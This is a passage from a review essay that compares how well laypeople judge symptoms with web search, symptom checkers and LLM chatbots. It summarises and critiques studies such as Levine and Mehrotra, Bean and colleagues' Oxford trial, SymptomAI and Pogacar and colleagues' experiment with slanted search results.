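| Right, then wrong | 268 | 329 |
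| Wrong both times | about 2,030 | about 960 |

After searching, 9.6% of the 5,000 participants corrected a wrong diagnosis, while 5.4% replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. The net gain was 210 correct diagnoses, or 4.2% of participants. They searched for about 1,000 hours in total, which is nearly five hours for each additional correct diagnosis.

After searching, people were more likely to correct a wrong triage decision than to abandon a right one. About 24% of those who were wrong at first became right, while 9% of those who were right became wrong. The gains and losses still almost cancelled out, because nearly three times as many people had started out right. Searching may have helped people spot their mistakes, or those who were wrong may simply have been less sure and readier to try another answer.

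Levine and Mehrotra describe the 85% whose diagnosis didn't flip as anchored on their original answer. The share who gave the same answer twice was probably lower. The 478 and 268 people in the table add up to everyone counted as changing, so people who replaced one wrong diagnosis with another apparently counted as anchored. So did people who went from "see a doctor today" to "call an ambulance", because those two answers were grouped together.

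Even so, these results show little sign of deference. If people had simply adopted what they read, many more answers should have changed, unless the pages mostly matched what they already thought. The 2,220 who had the right diagnosis from the start were sensible to keep it, since good pages would have supported it. The 2,030 who stayed wrong are harder to interpret, because they may have read the correct diagnosis and dismissed it, or never found it. Levine and Mehrotra asked which kinds of site had helped most, but don't report what the pages contained.

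The researchers suggest that people searched for material to justify their first decision. That fits how little their decisions changed, though it is a little surprising that people who had found such support felt no more confident afterwards. The experiment also shows more about how people treat a range of information than about how they treat a verdict. Experiments in which researchers slanted the search results, covered in a later section, are a better test of whether people defer to what they read.

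### Naming the illness and choosing the care

Before searching, people correctly named the illness in 67.4% of the cases suited to care at home, but in only 40.4% of emergencies. They were better at triage in emergencies, correctly judging how urgently care was needed in 87.0% of them, compared with 69.3% of the home-care cases. People can recognise an emergency without knowing its cause, and they may know they have a cold but still be unsure whether to seek care.

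Participants who rated their own health as poor were 16 percentage points better at diagnosis than otherwise similar people in excellent health, perhaps because they had seen more illness, but they were no better at triage. A single score for "judging symptoms" would hide this difference.

The 87% for emergencies is only partly reassuring, because the two-way scoring counts a person as right even if they would book a same-day appointment for a relative with a heart attack. Levine and Mehrotra chose this scoring because physicians were inconsistent about which cases needed an emergency department and which could wait a few hours. Guessing at random between the two options would also get half of the cases right. The other 13% of people given an emergency would have waited longer than a day or not sought care at all.

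### Would they have improved without searching?

Everyone in the experiment searched, so it can't show how people would have done if they had spent another 12 minutes thinking without searching. Being asked the same question twice may have prompted some people to reconsider. It may also have made others reluctant to contradict themselves, in which case the experiment understates the value of searching.

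The vignettes were also much tidier than real illness. They included only the relevant symptoms and left out unrelated details such as a sore knee or a bad night's sleep, but deciding what is relevant is a large part of describing a real illness. Participants were only imagining that a relative was ill, although they reported more anxiety about the more serious cases, and the 12 minutes they spent suggest that they took the task seriously.

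*A randomized controlled trial of online symptom searching* (Martin, Quaye and colleagues, 2019) studied real patients and included a comparison group. The researchers approached 300 people with new, low-urgency symptoms in the waiting rooms of two emergency departments in Baltimore. One group searched Google with its health features, such as panels of physician-reviewed information, switched on. Another searched with these features switched off, and the rest didn't search. Each participant listed up to three possible diagnoses, and so did the clinician who saw them.

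The patient and the clinician agreed on at least two diagnoses for 27.0% of the first group, 28.3% of the second and 23.8% of those who didn't search. The two search groups together did about 4 percentage points better than those who didn't search, close to the gain Levine and Mehrotra found, but the trial was too small to distinguish this from chance. The results are compatible with anything from a 30% reduction in the odds of agreement to a doubling.

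Some features of the trial would have made a benefit hard to find. Nearly half of the patients had already looked up their symptoms before they arrived, including half of the group that didn't search during the trial. The typical search in the waiting room lasted under four minutes. Google's health panels appeared for "chest pain" but not for "my chest has been hurting for 2 weeks", which Google later fixed. Some of the researchers worked at Google, which had an interest in a good result, but the trial didn't produce one. The patients had already come to the hospital, so the trial provides no evidence about triage. Searching didn't appear to raise anxiety, but this isn't strong evidence because patients gave their second anxiety rating after seeing a clinician.

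### Symptom checkers

A symptom checker is a website or app that takes a person's symptoms and returns possible causes, advice on where to seek care (triage), or both. It resembles a chatbot more than a page of search results does, because it responds to the person's own symptoms. Semigran, Linder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage*, tested 23 free checkers on 45 vignettes, divided equally between emergencies, cases for ordinary medical care and cases for self-care. The checkers put the correct diagnosis first 34% of the time and included it in their top 20 suggestions 58% of the time. They gave the right triage advice in 57% of tests, ranging from 33% to 78% across checkers. *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services* describes a later comparison by the same team, in which physicians put the correct diagnosis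 first in 72% of cases.

*Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons* (Schmieding, Mörgeli and colleagues, 2021) used a less demanding standard than doctors. The researchers gave the 45 vignettes, in plainer language, to 91 US adults without medical training and compared their answers with those of the 15 symptom checkers that gave triage advice in the 2015 audit.

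| Correct triage, average % | Symptom checkers | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 80.6 | 67.5 |
| Ordinary medical care | 58.5 | 68.4 |
| Self-care | 30.6 | 46.7 |
| All cases | 58.0 | 60.9 |

The symptom checkers and laypeople had almost equal overall scores but made different mistakes. The checkers made 3.5 overtriage errors for every undertriage error, compared with 1.5 for laypeople. They sent about a quarter of the self-care cases to emergency care, while laypeople sent only 4%. One checker, iTriage, recommended emergency care for every case, so it could not help anyone decide whether they had an emergency.

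These laypeople seem much worse at recognizing emergencies than Levine and Mehrotra's participants, who got 87% right. Most of that difference could come from the scoring, because Schmieding and colleagues used three levels of care and marked people wrong if they chose an ordinary appointment for an emergency.

Five years after the original audit, a team including several of the same researchers tested 22 checkers on the same 45 vignettes. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* (Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues, 2022) reports that median triage accuracy changed little, from 59.1% in 2015 to 55.8%, but that errors shifted from excessive caution towards missed emergencies. Among checkers able to recommend self-care, the share of self-care cases sent to emergency care fell from 18% to 3%. The share of emergencies recognised also fell, from 79% to 57%.

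Diagnosis, meanwhile, seems to have improved. The median symptom checker listed the right illness first in 45.5% of cases, up from 35.5%, although the vignettes had been public for years and developers may have tuned their products to them. Even when a checker listed the right illness first, its triage advice was wrong in 88 of 234 tests.

A symptom checker's score depends heavily on the test. According to *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, Symptomate scored 11.5% in one study and 77.8% in another. The same review found that most studies used invented, clear-cut cases, unlike the muddled ones people tend to type in. Average scores for laypeople varied much less, from 47% to 62%. A good checker could therefore improve on many people's unaided judgement if they took its advice.

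Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, tested whether advice from a symptom checker or ChatGPT helped people choose the right level of care. They gave each of 600 people in Germany one of 27 vignettes based on real patients' descriptions of their symptoms. Each person chose a level of care, saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, one of the better symptom checkers, and then chose again. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada. With ChatGPT, it was 54.8% before the advice and 54.2% after.

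Most people kept their first choice, 73% with Ada and 83% with ChatGPT, so anchoring isn't limited to search. But those who changed their choice after seeing Ada's advice more often chose less urgent care, and correct answers in the self-care cases rose from 13% to 37%. After seeing ChatGPT's advice, those who changed mostly chose more urgent care, and correct self-care answers fell from 16% to 8%. Ada had solved 19 of the 27 vignettes in earlier testing, so a person who copied it would have been right about 70% of the time. People got a good part of the benefit of deferring to Ada while mostly keeping to their own judgement.

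Kopka and colleagues also report how often people followed right and wrong advice, which would directly measure appropriate reliance, but their counts are inconsistent. They count 170 people who were wrong at first and then saw correct advice from Ada, but only about 141 people in the Ada group were wrong at first. The overall accuracy figures are therefore safer to use. The experiment also showed people a fixed page of advice, whereas an Oxford trial described in the next section let participants talk to the chatbots.

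Interviews with another 24 people suggest why advice sometimes makes symptoms seem more urgent. Several participants decided to see a doctor quickly because they could no longer make sense of the case after reading a long list of possible causes or advice that conflicted with their first impression. One had been fairly sure the symptoms weren't urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst possibilities first.

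### How often people search before a diagnosis

Search logs can show what people did about their symptoms, but rarely whether it was the right thing to do. Hochberg, Allon and Yom-Tov (2020), in *Assessment of the Frequency of Online Searches for Symptoms Before Diagnosis*, looked through a year of US queries on Microsoft's Bing for people who announced a diagnosis in phrases such as "I was diagnosed with COPD" (a chronic lung disease). They found 12,367 such people across 20 conditions and checked whether each had earlier searched for a symptom of the condition.

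On average across the conditions, 15.5% of people had searched for their symptoms before being diagnosed. The figure was 30.8% for coronary heart disease and angina but only 1.8% for cellulitis, a skin infection that causes a red, painful patch and is usually diagnosed quickly. Searching was more common for conditions with a longer gap between the first symptom search and the diagnosis. People with a slow diagnosis have more time to search, but Hochberg and colleagues suggest that people who search may also put off seeing a doctor. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

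The true share of people who search first is probably higher than 15.5%. The method missed symptoms described in everyday words, searches on other search engines, and searches from before the year began. In the Baltimore waiting rooms, 46% of patients said they had looked up their symptoms before coming. *Harnessing Internet Search Data as a Potential Tool for Medical Diagnosis* describes a study in which Asch and colleagues examined the Google histories shared by 103 emergency patients. About 6% of all their searches were about health, compared with 15% in the week before the visit.

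### Does searching lead to a visit?

People search more as a doctor's visit approaches, but that doesn't mean the searching causes the visit. White and Horvitz, in *From Health Search to Health Care*, studied 9,740 people whose logs contained a query for a medical professional or facility, such as "dermatologist 98033". Searches for symptoms rose around the time of the first such query and then fell. About three weeks later, searches for harmless explanations spiked, perhaps because a doctor had suggested one. White and Horvitz could not confirm that anyone had seen a doctor.

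They also surveyed 489 Microsoft employees about their last visit to a medical facility. When asked what had put them "over the threshold", 22% mentioned something they had found on the web. The share was 31% among people who said they knew little about medicine and 14% among those who said they knew a lot, so the people least able to judge the information seem to have acted on it most. But because the survey only covered visits people had made, it could not show how often a search persuaded someone to stay at home.

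Population-wide data at least include people who did not see a doctor. *Associations Between Online Search Trends and Outpatient Visits for Common Medical Symptoms* (Heumann and Steinhubl, 2025) compared US Google searches with estimated outpatient visits from 2004 to 2019. Searches for "cough" roughly tripled, while visits for coughs fell by 41.5% after adjustment for population growth. For sore throats, searches nearly quadrupled and visits fell by 40%. Searches for "stomach pain" grew almost sixfold, but visits hardly changed.

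Over 16 years, symptom searches rose while doctor visits fell, the opposite of what we would expect if looking up a cough usually frightened people into seeing a doctor. Heumann and Steinhubl suggest that many people found enough reassurance online to stay at home. The statistical support for this is mixed. Under their more cautious treatment of missing data, past searches helped to predict visits for coughs but not for sore throats or stomach pain. The two trends could also have separate causes, since far more people were using the internet for every purpose by 2019. Cost is another possible cause. In a 2019 Gallup survey that Heumann and Steinhubl cite, a third of respondents said that they or a relative had put off treatment in the past year because of cost. Such people may search because they can't afford an appointment, and stay at home whatever they find.

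## Do people judge their symptoms better with a chatbot than with a search engine?

In the most direct comparison so far, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), 1,298 UK adults received descriptions of an illness and used either a chatbot or whichever of their usual sources they chose. The chatbot users were worse at naming what might be wrong and no better at deciding where to go for help. Yet when the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the same chatbots, the chatbots named a likely illness in nearly every case.

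### A chatbot against whatever people use at home

Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and revised each one until they agreed on the right level of care, which could be self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, accident and emergency, or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case, and the researchers combined their lists into an answer key. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and the key includes meningitis and subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Unlike Levine and Mehrotra's vignettes, these scenarios also described the patient's daily life and medical history, so participants had to work out which facts mattered.

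Most participants worked through two scenarios, imagining that they were the patient. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site, and some relied on what they already knew. Everyone then chose a level of care and listed all the conditions they thought relevant to their choice. An answer counted as correct if at least one condition matched the doctors' list, and wrong guesses were not penalised.

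In every chatbot group, fewer than about 34.5% of answers named a relevant condition. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). Odds are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, so this doesn't mean that 76% more people succeeded. If a third of chatbot users named a relevant condition, their odds were 0.5 and the control group's were 0.88, which means about 47% of the control group named one. The control group was also more likely to name one of the serious "red flag" conditions on the doctors' lists. The paper's abstract describes the chatbot users as "no better than the control group", which is true of triage but understates how poorly they did on diagnosis.

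The four groups performed about equally on triage. They chose the right level of care 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and all four tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. Chatbot users chose slightly more urgent care, which would fit developers' incentive to make chatbots cautious, but the difference could be chance.

Participants answered only once, after using their chatbot or other sources, so the trial can't show whether the control group's sources helped them or the chatbots held the other groups back. In Levine and Mehrotra's experiment, 12 minutes of searching improved diagnosis by 4 percentage points. The control group's lead in this trial was probably about three times that. The two experiments used different cases and scoring, but search seems unlikely to explain the whole lead. Some people with a chatbot may have set aside a sensible idea of their own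 or put less effort into the task.

On their project's website, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. That goes a little further than the trial's results support, since the groups did equally well on triage. The control group could also use the NHS website, which gives free, reliable advice. People in a country without an equivalent might get less from searching.

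### Where the right answers went

Bean and colleagues measured the chatbots' performance at two points before the participants gave their answers, which shows where correct diagnoses were lost.

| Relevant condition named, % of cases | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| By the model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
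| By the participant, in the final answer | under 34.5 | under 34.5 | under 34.5 |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversations with participants, they did so in about 69%, a drop of 26 percentage points. Participants' own answers named one at least 34 points less often than the conversations did. The larger drop came after a relevant condition had appeared on the participant's screen.

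The chatbots mentioned 2.21 possible conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, and 38.7% of those were on the list, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the chatbots' suggestions.

Wrong guesses did not lower the score, so a participant who listed every condition the chatbot mentioned would have scored between 66% and 73%, about twice what participants actually scored. By this measure, participants relied on the chatbot far too little. But the chatbot had given them little to rely on, since most of the two or three conditions it suggested were wrong. The question also asked for the conditions that had influenced their decision, which may not have included every condition they had read about.

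Deferring completely to the models would have helped people less with triage. Even when given the whole scenario, GPT-4o chose the right level of care in only 64.7% of cases, Command R+ in 55.5% and Llama 3 in 48.8%. By itself, Llama 3 did not do significantly better than the people who used it.

### What went wrong in the conversations

To find out why the chatbots did worse with people, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one chosen at random for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. One person given the gallstones scenario didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, though all of these could have pointed to gallstones.

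Several participants mostly asked closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress. A chatbot can answer a question like that accurately without mentioning the real cause. One participant held information back to test the chatbot's suggestions against it later.

The chatbots also made mistakes. In two conversations, the chatbot gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term that had little to do with the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One chatbot told a participant in the UK to call an incomplete American phone number and recommended Australia's emergency line.

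In the most worrying example, two people given the headache scenario described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o. It told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency between nearly identical messages, but only the person who got the right advice had said that the headache came on suddenly, an important clue to a haemorrhage. A doctor would have asked the other person how it started. The advice to lie down was still wrong, because the symptoms that person described were enough to suggest meningitis.

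Some participants coped well with chatbot mistakes. In a kidney-stone scenario, Llama 3 misread the symptoms at first, but the participant guided it to the right answer. Thirty transcripts are too few to show how often each of these things happens.

The participants may not have noticed that the chatbots failed to help them. People who used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes, even though they did worse at diagnosis.

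### Which of these problems searchers also have

People who use search engines also leave things out, and usually type much less. But an incomplete description probably does less harm in a search. A web page about gallstones describes where the pain is felt and when it tends to come, and readers can recognise these details even if they never typed them. A chatbot compares the symptoms with the illness for the person, using only what they have told it. This could explain some of the control group's lead, especially since so many of them ended up on NHS pages that describe symptoms for the public, but Bean and colleagues didn't test it.

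Closed questions are a problem with both chatbots and search engines, because both tend to return what the question suggests. Users of both also have to choose between competing explanations, and a search usually gives them more than the two or so that a chatbot offers. Small changes in wording matter in search too, as they did for Google's health panels in the Baltimore trial.

The inconsistent advice about the headache seems more specific to chatbots. A search for a severe headache with a stiff neck might well return a page that recommends resting in a dark room, but other results would probably mention meningitis. The participant who received GPT-4o's bad advice had no other result to compare it with.

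### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

Much more capable models have long since replaced the three in the trial. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but they think it is unclear whether people who use them will make better decisions. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a GP who worked on the trial argues that studies of triage with newer systems suggest the same problems remain. But many triage tests have no human user, so they can't settle whether people make better decisions with newer models.

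A new model could do very well in tests with simulated patients and still not help real ones. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with a language model playing each participant. The simulated participants named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real ones. They also did well in different scenarios from the real participants, and the correlation between the two groups for naming conditions was close to zero.

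Few trials seem to use the newest models and also score people's own answers. A Chinese trial comes close. According to the registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2025), it planned to recruit 6,360 participants, who would each read one of 48 vignettes, give a diagnosis and level of care, and then answer again after using either a search engine or a DeepSeek chatbot. This is almost Levine and Mehrotra's design with a chatbot group added, and it would show whether people gained more from a chatbot than from searching. The trial finished in July 2025, but the entry contains no results, and its models are now old too. It also excluded people who finished in under six minutes with the chatbot, but set the cutoff at three minutes for the search engine, which could leave the chatbot group with more careful participants.

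Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues in which patients made more appropriate decisions about care after using an AI platform for assessing symptoms. Decisions about care are the right thing to measure, but the platform was a dedicated symptom tool, which may work quite differently from a general chatbot.

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE, a diagnostic chatbot that Google built on a 2025 model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. At a Boston clinic, 100 patients talked to AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms, summarised their answers so that they could correct any mistakes, and then suggested diagnoses. Researchers checked the patients' records eight weeks after the appointments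 and found that AMIE had listed the final diagnosis in 90% of cases and had included it in its first three suggestions in 75%.

These are impressive results for real illnesses, though some features of the study would have helped AMIE. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the patients' doctors saw AMIE's list before the appointment, which may have made them more likely to choose a diagnosis from it. The study had no comparison group, and it scored only the diagnoses made by AMIE and the doctors, so it doesn't show what patients believed at the end of the conversation.

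So newer systems can often work out what is wrong with a real person from a conversation, and they do this more reliably than the chatbots in the Oxford trial. The larger drop in accuracy in that trial occurred between the chatbot's suggestions and people's answers, and these studies provide little evidence on whether that drop has shrunk.

### When the chatbot asks the questions

The best evidence on how to prevent the first loss comes from *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, who also work at Google, offered a chatbot to US users of the Fitbit health app between June 2025 and April 2026. In all, 13,917 people completed at least one conversation about their own symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the chatbot that ran the conversation differently.

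| Version | What the chatbot did |
|---|---|
| Base | Let the user lead, as in an ordinary chat with Gemini |
| Fixed questions | Asked a set list of questions that doctors learn in training, in at most six turns |
| Flexible questions | Covered the same topics, but could reword questions or drop irrelevant ones |
| Dynamic, live updates | Chose its own questions and revised its list of diagnoses after every turn |
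| Dynamic, final list only | Chose its own questions and gave its list at the end |

The standard questions covered details such as where the symptom was, when it began, how severe it was, and what made it better or worse. Every version eventually showed the user a list of possible diagnoses. The app asked people whether a health professional had given them a diagnosis. If they had not yet seen one, it asked again two weeks later. In total, 1,228 people reported a diagnosis. For 517 of them, doctors judged whether the chatbot's top five suggestions included that diagnosis.

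All four versions that asked questions did significantly better than the base version, with accuracy 27.6% higher on average. The two that used standard questions included the right diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, and the two that chose their own questions did so in 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The base version's accuracy was therefore about 59% if the 27.6% is a relative difference, or 47% if it is in percentage points.

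All four versions got more information out of people before reaching a final list. A fixed checklist did at least as well as letting the model decide what to ask, so the gain didn't depend on the model choosing the questions. The chatbot didn't have to withhold its opinion until the end either, since the version that updated its list after every turn also beat the base version.

Breda and colleagues also had doctors read the same conversations and write their own lists. The chatbot's lists were significantly more accurate, particularly when the doctors felt unsure. However, the doctors could only read the conversations, whereas in a surgery they would have asked their own questions and could have examined the patient. Breda and colleagues acknowledge this but think it made little difference, because the chatbot also did better in conversations that the doctors judged to be complete.

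Several things could have distorted the comparison between versions. Only 9% of the people who completed a conversation reported a diagnosis, and some of them already had it when they started, which may have shaped how they described their symptoms. About 40,000 people enrolled, but most never completed a conversation. If long interviews drove impatient people away, the remaining users of the versions that asked questions would have been more cooperative. Even so, random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a comparison between separate products.

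*SymptomAI* also misleadingly describes the Oxford result as a fall in the AI's accuracy from about 95% to 34.5% once laypeople were involved. The lower figure is the share of participants' own answers that were correct. The Oxford chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, which is the fairer comparison with the 72% to 78% that SymptomAI's question-asking versions achieved. On these figures, SymptomAI's advantage over the older chatbots is small. It also had five chances to include the right diagnosis, while the Oxford chatbots typically mentioned only two or three conditions. Even this comparison is rough, because the real illnesses in the Fitbit study may have been harder to identify than the Oxford scenarios.

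Breda and colleagues' results support letting the chatbot ask the questions, but don't show that it would help people judge their symptoms better than a search would. The study had no group that used a search engine, and it did not test whether people understood the list or chose correctly from it.

### Is the fault in the models, the users or the conversation?

About half of the sampled conversations in the Oxford trial began with an incomplete description. It would be unfair to blame the users for this, since patients give doctors incomplete descriptions too, and doctors respond by asking questions. Bean and colleagues argue that a medical chatbot needs some of a doctor's skill at interviewing, because patients may not know which symptoms are important. In a classic study of outpatients by Hampton and colleagues, doctors who had read the referral letter and interviewed the patient reached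 the diagnosis that was eventually accepted in 66 of 80 cases.

There is also evidence that some models are bad at questioning patients. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), junior hospital doctors and two chatbots questioned the same simulated patients in 60 difficult cases. The doctors reached the right diagnosis in 48% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 32% and GPT-4o in 28%. In *SymptomAI*, where the doctors could only read transcripts, the chatbot did better than the doctors. Doctors' advantage may therefore lie mostly in deciding what to ask, although the two studies also used different models and cases.

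Researchers at a Boston hospital group found a similar weakness in 21 models. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but failed more than 80% of the time to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis, the list of illnesses a doctor considers before the evidence is complete. The lead author, Arya Rao, said the models were good once the data was complete but struggled "at the open-ended start of a case", which is the stage someone is at when they first describe a pain to a chatbot.

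Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) found in *BayesBench* that older open models, including versions of Llama 3, judged the urgency of symptoms less well when they talked with a simulated patient than when they only observed the same evidence. This might partly explain why chatbots did worse with participants than on their own, but it's unclear whether current models have the same weakness.

The Fitbit trial improved accuracy substantially by changing only the chatbot's instructions, which suggests that much of the problem comes from how developers set up the conversation rather than from the models. Breda and colleagues note that all the major consumer chatbots let the user lead, and don't insist on gathering information before suggesting a diagnosis. Sayres and colleagues report that in an earlier Google experiment, a chatbot designed to gather information asked a clarifying question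 in 87.7% of its first replies, compared with 8.0% for the ordinary chatbot. The experimental chatbot put its questions and its provisional answer in separate columns, so users could get something useful before answering all the questions.

### The argument that tests begin too late

Most tests of medical chatbots skip the opening of the conversation, which may be the hardest part. They begin with a written case in which someone has already selected and ordered the symptoms. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) use the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a patient's vague first complaint and a usable description of the problem. They argue that a high score on ready-made cases doesn't show that a chatbot can close this gap.

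Their main example is a patient who writes "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". In July 2026, ChatGPT replied with a long message about sipping fluids and eating bland food, followed by a list of warning signs. It asked about major medical conditions only at the end. If the patient has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection, the vomiting could be a sign of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Someone that ill might stop reading before reaching the question.

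To see how common this was, Hua and colleagues wrote four cases that began with a vague or innocent-sounding message and became more serious as the patient revealed more. They tested the cases on recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, 12 combinations in all. In nine of the 12, the model's first reply recommended home care before the patient had answered any questions. The researchers then added a short instruction telling the model to ask about the most important facts first, correct unsafe plans, recommend a suitable level of care and finish with a summary for a clinician. With this instruction, none of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice too early.

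That improvement is less striking than it looks, because the instruction told the models to do what the researchers then counted. The models also still missed important questions. Without the instruction, none of the three asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medication in its first reply, and with it only one did. Hua and colleagues tested only a few cases, none with real patients, and chose them to illustrate the problem. But the experiment shows that recent models often give advice before they have enough information, and that part of this is easy to change.

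When a patient's first message sounded alarming ("chest hurt"), all three models began with emergency warning signs and asked questions even without the instruction. This suggests that chatbots are most likely to skip the questions when a serious illness begins with a mild complaint, which is also when patients are least likely to suspect it.

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, object to an exam-style test of triage that stopped the chatbot from asking clarifying questions. *CARE-Bench* (2026) uses the message "I feel dizzy" to show why one long answer may be a poor response to a vague complaint. Someone who is dizzy and weak on one side of the body needs emergency care at once, but someone who skipped a meal and soon recovered may need only simple advice. A reply that covers both possibilities leaves the user to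 work out which one applies, when one or two well-chosen questions could settle it.

Testing chatbots from the first message would fix only part of the problem. Good questions can help a chatbot reach the right diagnosis, but people in the Oxford trial often failed to use the right diagnosis when they had it. Bean and colleagues think that better ways of conveying information to users would make a large difference. Asking questions might also help people use the diagnosis, if it let the chatbot give one well-supported explanation instead of several loose possibilities. Testing this would require a trial that scores people's own decisions.

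Another approach is to help patients explain their symptoms to a clinician instead of asking them to choose between diagnoses. When Hua and colleagues added their instruction, they got a summary that the patient could read out to a clinician in 10 of 12 cases, compared with none before. Google tested a similar idea on a larger scale in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), a trial offered to 5,960 US adults. It compared an ordinary chatbot with two versions that led people through structured preparation for an appointment. Clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive, and people who had them were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. The trial didn't measure whether their appointments went better, and preparing for an appointment doesn't help people decide whether they need one.

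## How far did people follow search results that were wrong?

Most of Levine and Mehrotra's participants kept their first diagnosis after searching, but the study didn't control what they read, so those who stayed wrong may never have seen the right answer. In *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions*, Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (2017) chose which results people saw. When most of the results were wrong, people made worse decisions than they did with no results.

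### Ten treatments and a slanted page

Sixty university students each judged ten treatments, such as melatonin for jet lag, insoles for back pain and cinnamon for diabetes. They could answer "helps", "does not help" or "inconclusive". The correct answers came from Cochrane reviews, which bring together the clinical evidence on a treatment. Five treatments worked and five didn't, so "inconclusive" was always wrong. But Pogacar and colleagues counted a decision as harmful only if it was the opposite of the correct answer, reasoning that an undecided person would keep looking.

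The students judged two treatments without search results. For each of the other eight, they saw what looked like an ordinary page of ten search results and could open as many as they liked. Either eight results were right and two wrong, or the reverse. The researchers also put the first correct result in either first or third place.

| Results shown | Correct, % | Opposite of the truth, % | "Inconclusive", % |
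|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 20 | 37 |
| Mostly wrong, first correct result in first place | 23 | 35 | 42 |
| Mostly wrong, first correct result in third place | 23 | 41 | 36 |
| Mostly right, first correct result in third place | 59 | 13 | 28 |
| Mostly right, first correct result in first place | 70 | 6 | 24 |

(The last column is calculated from the other two.)

Accuracy was 43% without search results, 23% with mostly wrong results, and 65% with mostly right ones. Choosing at random among the three answers would have scored 33%. The mostly wrong pages always included two correct results, at least one of them in the top three, but students who saw these pages still did worse than students who saw no results.

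The students were also poor at telling good pages from bad. Mostly right pages raised the share who chose the right answer from 43% to 65%, an increase of 22 percentage points. Mostly wrong pages raised the share who chose the wrong answer from 20% to 38%, an increase of 18 points. By this measure, wrong information was nearly as persuasive as correct information.

The slant was similar to one that White and Hassan had found in a real search engine, where 81% of the top ten results about a treatment said it helped and only 7% said it didn't. A mostly wrong page is therefore realistic for a treatment that doesn't work, but much less so for one that does, because eight of the ten results would have to say it doesn't help. Splitting Pogacar and colleagues' figures by treatment shows that accuracy fell more in the realistic case. Mostly wrong results cut it from 38% to 10% for the five ineffective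 treatments, and from 48% to 37% for the five effective ones. Half of the students who judged cinnamon for diabetes without seeing search results correctly said that it doesn't help, but none of the 24 who saw a mostly wrong page did.

The students were only pretending to need an answer, and they couldn't run a second search when the results looked odd. A patient with more at stake might check more carefully, or might be more eager to believe good news. The paper opens with the case of Wei Zexi, a 21-year-old Chinese student with a rare cancer. He found a hospital through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu, and his family reportedly spent about $30,000 on an experimental treatment there. The treatment didn't help, and he died in 2016.

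### The lean towards "it helps"

People tend to think treatments work, even before they search. When the students in Pogacar and colleagues' experiment saw no search results, they answered "helps" 45 times and "does not help" 31 times, although half the treatments helped and half did not. When they saw results, they answered "helps" 196 times and "does not help" 129 times, although equal numbers of pages favored each answer.

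Ryen White of Microsoft had already found a similar preference in *Beliefs and Biases in Web Search* (2013), which combined a survey of searchers with human ratings of search results. People favoured pages that answered "yes" to health questions. White and Horvitz then tracked people's beliefs during a search in *Belief Dynamics and Biases in Web Search* (2015). Online participants saw the name of a treatment, such as acupuncture for insomnia, and rated the chance that it worked from 0 to 100. They rated it again after each page they opened and once more at the end. A third of the 201 treatments worked, a third didn't and a third had inconclusive evidence, but the average rating before searching was 61.

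After people saw ordinary results from Microsoft's Bing, 53% of ratings moved towards "helps" and 17% moved the other way. Those results leaned towards "helps", so White and Horvitz ran a second experiment with equal numbers of pages on each side, in random order. Ratings still moved towards "helps" more often, by 43% to 25%, but the gap was smaller.

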